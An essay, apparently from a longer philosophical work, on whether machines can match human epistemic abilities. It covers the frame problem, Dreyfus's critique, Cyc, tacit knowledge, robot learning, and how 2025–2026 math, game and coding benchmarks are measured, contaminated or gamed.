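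Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the differences remain even when a model's answers are accurate, so to that extent the differences are compatible with a model matching human performance. But in describing some of them, they also make claims about what models can do, and those claims could be false. A programmer could have a model answer each question twenty times and reply "I don't know" unless at least eighteen of the answers agree. This system withholds judgement and admits ignorance based on a measure of its own uncertainty. The check lies outside the model, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves attribute human caution to distinct neural systems that detect conflicts and errors. How well the check works would have to be tested, since a model can give the same wrong answer twenty times.

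They worry mainly about users. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. This could well happen, and it would make people worse at gaining knowledge, but it would not show that machines are bad at it.

### Judging whether a goal is worth having

The philosopher Sasha Mudd thinks that the usual comparison of machines with people leaves out half of what reason does. In a 2026 Aeon essay, quoted in Science and Culture, she describes a computer scientist saying that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd likens this to David Hume's view that reason only finds the means to ends that the passions supply. Immanuel Kant held that people can also use reason to judge whether an end is worthy of them and whether pursuing it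 treats others merely as tools. On Mudd's Kantian view, prior states such as desires and drives push a mechanical being along, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future that it has imagined and proposed for itself. In an earlier column, Mudd warned that people who see intelligence as a mere instrument will find little reason to take the trouble to learn.

Machines can imagine a state of affairs that has never existed, as a chess program does whenever it considers a new position. Judging ends is a more serious challenge. A functionalist would say that a system judges its ends if it can compare them with its other commitments, consider objections and give up a goal that fails. The earlier Aeon essay similarly draws on Kant and Hegel to argue that people can analyse freedom and build it into machines. Mudd could reply that such a system would only be following the standards its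 makers gave it. But people get their first standards from parents and teachers, and earlier causes shape their brains too. If having a causal history prevents a machine from judging ends, it also prevents people from doing so, unless human reason somehow stands outside the causal order, as Kant believed.

Unlike the Chinese room argument, this objection could apply to performance. Choosing which open question to work on next is an epistemic capability, and it involves judging which ends are worth pursuing. A machine that pursued any question it was given, however pointless, would be a worse inquirer than a good scientist, even if it solved every problem faster. To test whether a machine can choose questions as well as scientists do, one could give a machine and a group of scientists the same budget and no instructions, then judge some years later whose questions had been worth asking.

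## Common sense, relevance and skill

Choosing a good research question requires telling what matters from what doesn't, which people do all day without noticing. AI researchers discovered how hard this is through a technical puzzle about logic, which they named the frame problem. Philosophers then used a wider version of it to argue that machines will never have common sense.

### What an action leaves unchanged

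John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the original puzzle in 1969, when they wanted programs to work out the results of actions by logic. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* needs only two rules:

- after someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour;
- after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the chair is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't include a rule that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer can add that rule, and another that painting a chair doesn't move it. Researchers call these additions frame axioms. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a program that deals with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000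 of them.

It would be better to have one default rule, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because in it new information never cancels an old conclusion. But a program has to be able to give up the conclusion that the chair is still blue if it learns that the movers dropped the chair into red paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow this. Early versions gave some absurd results, but the Encyclopedia now describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved".

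### A robot, a battery and a bomb

The wide problem is how to find what is relevant without checking everything. In *Frame Problem* (1998), Lormand considers it only superficially related to the narrow problem, but the wide problem is the one that matters for parity with humans. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room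 adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

Even with the default rule, these robots still have to find the exceptions. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it can assume that the teapot has stayed where it was, but it has to work out that a spoon in the cup has moved. What matters also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to notice that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to notice the bare shelf. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't limit in advance what might be relevant, and compared the robot's problem to Hamlet's, which is knowing when to stop thinking.

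Working out what is relevant is a harder problem for machines than storing large amounts of information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. The puzzle is how a machine would realise that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins.

Dennett called the frame problem everyone's problem, because the brain has to solve it too, and he did not conclude that machines can't think. A person making a midnight snack relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, somehow without ever having to think about it. If brains are physical systems, then some physical system can deal with relevance quickly enough.

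People also often overlook consequences they could have worked out, as novice chess players do. Fodor replied that pointing to human limits does not explain how people decide what to ignore. This is a fair objection to a theory of the mind, but a machine would match people if it ignored the right things as often as they do, whether or not anyone could explain how. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests part of an explanation: perception picks out dangers and opportunities and largely skips the neutral background, so an animal's needs would have filtered the facts before reasoning began.

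### Dreyfus against the rule-writers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a few million facts to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which of those facts mattered in a given situation. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus (2007) objects in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that a program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. It would need another frame to do that, and so on without end.

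Dreyfus held that people escape this regress because their common sense is mostly skill. A teacher who finds the classroom stuffy opens a window, and she pays attention to the chalk marks on the blackboard but ignores the ones on the desks. Years in classrooms have changed what she notices, so she doesn't select these facts from a list. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five levels of skill, from beginner to expert. A learner driver follows a rule, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An expert changes gear when it feels right for the hill, the load and the traffic, and usually can't state a rule that covers all three.

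Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested in a 1988 paper that there might be no theory of everyday physics. A child plays with water, sand and blocks for years and learns to recognise typical cases and respond to them. When researchers tried to turn this knowledge into facts and rules, they got either formulas too complicated to be in a child's mind or rules that took further common sense to apply.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. They did well at logic, which people had considered the highest form of intelligence, and badly at recognising patterns, which people share with animals. *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter from one of his books, calls this an irony. But his argument doesn't prove that rule-based programs must fail, because some set of rules might produce an expert's behaviour even if the expert follows no rules. He did show that people are unlikely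 to find such rules by asking experts or examining their own thoughts. This bears on the fifth premise, that someone can find the program.

It also concerns only one kind of rule. A neural network on a computer follows rules too, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for dealing with things like birthday parties. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted in 1988 that networks don't depend on every subject having a theory, and so avoid their main objection to symbolic AI.

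Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that a neural network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, but what counts as the same type depends on the context. If the designer limits the generalisations the network can make, the intelligence is the designer's. If the designer doesn't, the network may generalise in ways that people find bizarre. They thought that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to share our sense of what is reasonable. In 2007 Hubert Dreyfus wrote more definitely that computer models of human bodies and brains detailed enough for this "haven't a chance" of becoming real.

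Gracilla (1993), a philosophy and computer science student, noticed that Dreyfus moves here from an accurate criticism of traditional AI to a wider claim about all AI. The regress of frames supports the criticism but not the wider claim. That claim depends on how much of our sense of relevance requires a body like ours.

### Cyc's twenty-five million facts

Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language. Lenat (2019) reported that it had taken 35 years, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. After 40 years, Cyc contained 25 million entries.

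An article in Cognitive World defends the approach by comparing Cyc with Google's store of 70 billion facts. Each of Google's facts answers one question, while Cyc can combine its rules and assertions, of which it had 15 million at the time, to answer vastly more. This is an advantage, and people must also combine what they know, since nobody stores a separate sentence about mayonnaise and knives. But a system that can draw more conclusions can also draw more irrelevant ones, which was R1D1's problem.

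Cyc, Lenat's project to encode common sense, never made rule-based expert systems good enough to replace human specialists. Its critics infer that much of what experts know can't be stated. One project's failure is not enough to show this, because Lenat's team might have chosen the wrong facts or used them badly. But after forty years of work, the failure is strong evidence against writing down common sense by hand.

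### Denning's five kinds of tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning extends the criticism from rule-based programs to all machines. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, traces the error back to Turing's assumption that intelligence doesn't need a body. His argument is about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea by saying that we know more than we can tell. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he says elude machine learning:

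- common sense;
- everyday dealings with other people and the surroundings;
- feelings and perceptions;
- performance skills, such as playing the violin;
- social and historical culture.

He calls the obstacle the representation problem, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can compute only with data and instructions that have a physical form it can process.
2. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into words or other symbols.
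3. So nobody can give tacit knowledge to a machine.
4. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
5. So machines will not reach human-level intelligence.

Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse were more cautious in an earlier column in Communications of the ACM. Language models infer from what people have written, and people can't write about what they know only tacitly. Denning and Rousse therefore conclude that it "seems unlikely" that the models could infer such knowledge.

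### Abilities that nobody wrote down

The third step of Denning's argument doesn't follow from the first two. A violinist may be unable to describe how she plays, but a recording can store the sound, and sensors on the bow can record its pressure and speed. These data have a physical form even though nobody has described the skill. Kurt Fenstermacher similarly argued in a 2005 abstract, which appears in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, that a formal representation of what people know may still be possible when they can't state it.

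Learning systems regularly acquire abilities that nobody has spelled out as rules. No one could write rules for telling cats from dogs in photographs that worked nearly as well as a network trained on labelled examples. People learn this way too. A child learns to recognise dogs from examples, and her parents couldn't give her an adequate definition.

For a similar reason, the column's point about text is weaker than it looks. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Most of them can't state the rule, but they follow it in their writing, so a program can learn it from text. People can leave evidence of what they know in their writing without ever writing about it. Some kinds of knowledge leave much less evidence than others. Text contains very little about how a bow feels on a string, and a machine would need other data, or practice of its own, to learn bowing.

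Denning says that networks will form tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to read. He therefore accepts that a machine can have knowledge nobody stated, and his remaining claim is that this knowledge will differ from ours. It may well differ, but a machine with a different kind of tacit knowledge could still perform as well as people do. He also admits that how people store tacit knowledge is "largely a mystery", and if so, we can't rule out that a machine could store it too.

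Harry Collins, a sociologist who shares many of Dreyfus's doubts, makes a narrower claim. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, explains that Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out what apprentices learn from their masters, and even bodily skills, but not collective tacit knowledge, which people have only as members of a society. Lowney argues that self-driving cars haven't really proved Dreyfus and Collins wrong, because the two did identify important skills. But a car that copes with traffic has at least part of such a skill, since driving involves reading other people's intentions and knowing when they will give way. A harder test would be keeping up with changing manners and slang, which people do by living among others. A machine trained only once would fall behind, but it might keep up if it continued to learn from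 people.

Learned knowledge also changes the frame problem. Attention lets a transformer check a whole text quickly instead of going through a list of facts one by one, as R2D1 did. But training doesn't guarantee that the transformer gives weight to the right things.

Language models sometimes fail to work out the results of actions. *ProRAC* (2025) tested them on questions about the results of a series of actions, including with a method in which the model updates a description of the situation after each action. The remaining mistakes matched three old problems of symbolic AI: the frame problem, the ramification problem (accounting for indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup it is in), and the qualification problem (listing everything an action requires, such as an unblocked exhaust pipe for starting a car). These mistakes show that particular models are unreliable. They would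 point to a general barrier only if better models made them too.

### What a body adds

Denning says that a robot could imitate a violinist but could not grasp how she feels when she plays. This might be true of every machine, which would count against constitutive parity. But this inability affects performance only if the feeling contributes something to the playing that no other signal could. If a violinist presses harder because the string feels slack, for example, a force sensor can supply that information.

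Dreyfus's claim that a body determines what seems relevant is harder to answer. Stairs, chairs and door handles matter to people because of how human bodies move and tire. But those bodies vary widely. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands, yet had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Lenat took her as evidence that common sense doesn't require ordinary bodily experience. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, which others could move around in the world. He was right that she differed from a computer, but her case suggests that language can make up for a surprising amount of missing experience. Nobody knows the minimum experience that common sense requires.

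Machines can also have bodies. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that stored no model of the world and continually read their sensors instead. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but said that the robots, like ants, responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and could not learn that something new had become relevant. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that a system could learn what is relevant from the results of its actions, and what an action requires by trial and error.

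Recent robots do some of this. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a model called π0.5, which it tested on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, and from much larger amounts of data from other robots and the web. It did nearly as well as a version that was also trained on data from the test homes. It still made mistakes, but it worked without hand-written rules for where things like plates go in an unfamiliar kitchen.

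That November the company presented a successor, π\*0.6, that also learned from practice. The robots attempted tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, people took over to correct some of their mistakes, and a second network estimated how well each attempt was going. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The company ran these tests itself, on only a few tasks, and the results fall well short of an adult's general manual skill. But they are evidence that a machine can improve a physical skill by practicing it, which was supposed to require a living body.

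### Learning from few examples

Machines usually need far more data than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about thirteen. Alibaba trained its 2025 language model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the child also sees and touches things and inherits biases that evolved over a very long time. Qwen3 also learned 119 languages and dialects and many facts that no child knows. Even so, it seems clear that children get more from each sentence.

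Some small networks need much less. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with about five million adjustable numbers on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. The network then solved 87 per cent of a large set of very hard puzzles that were not in its training data. However, she had turned each training puzzle into a thousand variants, for example by swapping digits in ways that keep a puzzle valid. She knew that these changes make no difference, so the network did not have to learn it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had complained about this kind of help. A person who reads the rules of Sudoku can see without any examples that the digits could be replaced with letters.

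How much it matters that a system learns from few examples depends on the subject. Where data are plentiful, as with chess games or computer code, a learner that needs many examples can still become as good as one that needs few. But a physician facing an unfamiliar illness might have only thirty cases to learn from, and she can't wait for millions more. A machine could match her by applying extensive knowledge of other illnesses to those thirty cases, as she does.

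## What the performance of current systems shows

A single machine that did as well as the physician with her thirty cases would refute the claim that no machine could, because that claim covers every machine anyone could ever build. For the same reason, the failures of present machines don't prove the claim. Successes support parity much more slowly, because parity concerns every important capability, each capability applies to endlessly many cases, and a test covers only a small sample of them.

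Test results can still be evidence for or against parity. If machines improved at everything else for decades but remained very poor at one capability, that would be a reason to suspect a real obstacle. Successes are stronger evidence for parity when they come in very different fields and on problems unlike those the machine was trained on. But a good result is evidence of a capability only if the machine needed that capability to get it, and critics of AI testing think machines often get good results without the capability being tested.

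### From set problems to open ones

The research organisation Epoch AI tests mathematical ability with FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a version correcting errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected tier's 43 problems that September, and then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

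The two scores come from different sets of problems, and errors in the problems may have lowered the 2025 models' results. But this can't explain much of the rise, since those models must also have failed most of the problems without errors.

Open problems are a harder test than FrontierMath's Tier 4, where every problem already had a known answer. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI systems have solved a few. In one trial with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, warn against overstating the importance of such proofs. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the systems mostly search and recombine existing techniques very fast, and point out that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had tried them. But many professional mathematicians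 also work by recombining known techniques, so this criticism distinguishes the systems only from the best mathematicians.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In the Estonian radio commentary *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, Laas reports that some mathematicians called this a historic moment and others the destruction of a discipline. The manuscripts include a claimed proof, for a special class of geometric objects, of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. OpenAI warns that the results without such a proof could contain errors.

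Lean rejects faulty proofs, however persuasive, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose a model's formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is about sums of two primes, mistakenly counts 9 as prime. Lean would accept a valid proof of this easier claim. Checking the definitions and the final statement takes much less work than checking a long proof, but someone has to do it for each paper. We also can't infer a success rate from 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried.

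### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what their moves do and how to win. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. By late July, the best score was about 30 per cent. In September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

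Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as the record of a long game grows.

The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all of them can use the standard harness. But parity with humans is a question about artificial systems, and a system may include software that manages its memory, just as a person may take notes. The higher score is therefore more relevant to parity, as long as the features help with long tasks in general. If engineers had designed the features around these games, the engineers would deserve part of the credit.

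Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail at new kinds of problem, and the history of this test gives them some support. In March, when the games were new, people could solve them but machines could not. Six months later machines had largely caught up, but by then developers had had time to study this kind of game, preparation that people had not needed. Models' scores on the next unfamiliar test, before their developers have seen it, would be more informative.

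### Research and philosophy

Researchers also have to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went much the same way. Two cases are very few, judges who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the outcome suggests that these agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what it needed.

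AI systems have achieved even less in philosophy. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, knows of no well-documented case in which one has solved a philosophical problem, and he finds that current models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He is still optimistic, because an answer in metaphysics may depend on semantics, epistemology and physics, and machines can search all these subjects, turn published theories into formal logic and look for counterexamples on a scale no person could match.

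AI progress in philosophy will be hard to measure. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have no list of open questions that they agree are important. Nobody can easily build a benchmark like FrontierMath for philosophy, so philosophers have to judge the results themselves.

Philosophers' judgements of AI answers are hard to interpret. Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them over three years. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports that as these scholars became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but distinguished more sharply between that and what they considered genuine philosophy. A study of their opinions can't show whether they changed their standards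 to exclude AI or became better at recognising weaknesses in fluent writing.

In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and how many false alarms one accepts. It is also weak evidence of AI's philosophical ability, because a person may have supplied every idea in an article that AI helped to write.

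Two more ambitious projects use AI to do philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype in which AI systems examine sources, develop arguments, look for objections, and store the results for later inquiries to build on. It already processes about two billion tokens a day. Clay finds it more impressive than he ever imagined, but he is one of its two developers. In the *AI Philosophy Competition*, outside judges, including Chalmers, will assess essays written mainly by AI and announce the results at the end of January 2027. The rules allow some human guidance, so even a brilliant essay might not be the AI's work alone. Laas leaves open whether a language model could go beyond its training data and found a new school of philosophy.

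### When a test becomes a target

SWE-bench shows that benchmark scores can be misleading. Models taking this test must fix real faults in open-source software, and each project's own tests determine whether a fix works. By February 2026, the best systems were scoring around 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. That month, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected working fixes. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, which suggests that their training data included those fixes, a problem known as contamination.

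Tests that reject working fixes make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better because it can remember the answers. If the tests for all 82 flawed problems among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified reject most working fixes, a programmer who had never seen the official fixes could hardly score above 84 per cent. A model that scored higher would probably be remembering those fixes.

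A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes commercial code that is not on the public web. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap is partly due to the new tasks being longer and harder.

Contamination affects other tests too. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in every setting, so outsiders can rarely rule it out.

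Landgrebe and Smith see these failures as examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. In its general form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen without any leak. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company enters 20 equally good versions and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest-rated version will on average score about 19 points above its true level.

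### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

A test that nobody has leaked or gamed may still fail to measure what its designers intended. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1904 a panel of experts concluded that its abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans was reading people's faces to tell when to stop, and failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight.

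In psychology, a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. A test can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines. A student who passes a medical exam has probably understood some medicine, because nobody can memorise millions of similar questions. A language model may come much closer to memorising that many, so the same score is weaker evidence that it understands medicine. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests in which models still answered accurately after researchers had removed key information from the questions.

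To check for such shortcuts, Mitchell and Martha Lewis changed a set of puzzles on which GPT-3 had done about as well as people. In the original puzzles, for example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. For the new versions, they told solvers that the alphabet had a different order. If *t* and *w* had swapped places, the answer would be *pqrw*. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and some later models did much worse.

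Her group has also tested reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles with coloured grids. Solvers had to produce the right grid and state the rule behind it. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and models about 70 per cent. The models received the colours as numbers, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red, so a rule about larger and smaller numbers might fit the examples by accident. Such a rule would fail on a puzzle with different colours, but a score based only on correct grids would not show that a model had used it.

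These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But Mitchell's criticism is of the method, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she still maintains that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. Models also make mistakes that no person would make. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter describes how the statistician Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew it well but placed the labels almost at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter replied that this was probably an engineering problem that companies would solve in one to three years.

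### What leaks and shortcuts can't explain

Test designers can keep their problems secret. A model can't have memorised a problem that its makers never had, so a high score on a private set is better evidence of ability than one on a public set. Testing a commercial model weakens this protection, because the testers have to send the problems to the company's computers. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation calls the set it uses to test these models "semi-private".

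New results are even better evidence, because nobody could have leaked the answers. Strohmaier mentions an AI system's disproof of a long-standing conjecture in geometry and a new method, found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. The method needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the well-known method from 1969, and anyone can check it by working through the algebra. Open problems also pass Pfungst's test, since the person asking doesn't know the answer and can't give it away. She could still help by suggesting an approach, so a fair report of such a result has to include what people contributed.

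A commenter at Leiter Reports argues that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation makes little sense for data with very many features. The commenter is replying to a claim sceptics sometimes make, that language models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples in their training data. Suppose a new text has 1,000 independent features, each with a 99 per cent chance of falling within the range covered in training. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every new text would therefore lie outside the range in some respect, and a model that handles it well is already extrapolating in that sense.

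Goodhart's law also applies less to open problems than to benchmarks. If a company trains a model to prove new theorems and the model proves them, it has met the target by doing mathematics, and the proofs are valid whatever the company's motive. The company can still make the model look better than it is by choosing easy theorems or hiding failures.

This evidence does not make the scores on SWE-bench Verified reliable, and it supports parity with humans only in fields where machines have produced results that people can check. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models continue to make measurable progress on tests that resist contamination, though they call this progress more modest.

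### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they consider three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four hold that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

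Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this redefines artificial general intelligence. They use the term as its early theorists did, to mean flexible and reliable competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones. The two sides disagree more about what general intelligence requires than about what models can do.

| Question | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
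| What counts as evidence? | behaviour, as with other people | behaviour, and the process behind it |
| Do strange errors disqualify a system? | no, people have false memories and biases too | yes, if it fails systematically |
| Must it have goals of its own? | no, an oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent | yes |

Philosophers have criticised the standard that Chen and colleagues use, a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, yet Chen and colleagues call it a bias to require a body. Tim Maudlin objects to judging by behaviour at all, because a look-up table like Block's could give the same answers. He adds that we reasonably infer more from a person's answers than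 from a computer's, since we know that the person has a human brain and went to school.

The look-up table doesn't count against performance parity. Maudlin's point about background knowledge matters more because it supports Mitchell's warning that an exam designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. This is a reason to choose tests that a system is unlikely to pass without the ability in question, such as proving a new theorem, though it doesn't justify ignoring the machine's answers.

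Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material contained explicit statements of uncertainty. Knowing when to withhold judgement is an epistemic capability, so this is a difference in performance. The experiment dates from 2025, so it would be worth repeating with current models.

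Their economic argument is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But the estimate is a forecast, and productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) rejects the question as posed, arguing that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and that the answer is therefore yes in one sense and no in another. A commenter at Leiter Reports thinks that Chen and colleagues set too low a standard. The commenter doesn't expect a model to match specialists in every field, because no person can, but would expect a person with a model's memory, data and computing power to do far better than an ordinary one.

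Even if Chen and colleagues are right that current models are generally intelligent, those models may still not match humans in all important epistemic capabilities. Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, and a person can be generally intelligent without being able to prove theorems, run a laboratory or choose a good research question. A generally intelligent machine could likewise lack important epistemic capabilities. ARC-AGI-3 came out the month after their article, and the best model scored 0.5 per cent on games that people could solve. Chen and colleagues could treat this as one weakness in a generally intelligent system. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider learning an unfamiliar game close to what general intelligence means. They could accept Astra's much higher score in September and still ask how it would do on a game of a kind its makers had never seen.
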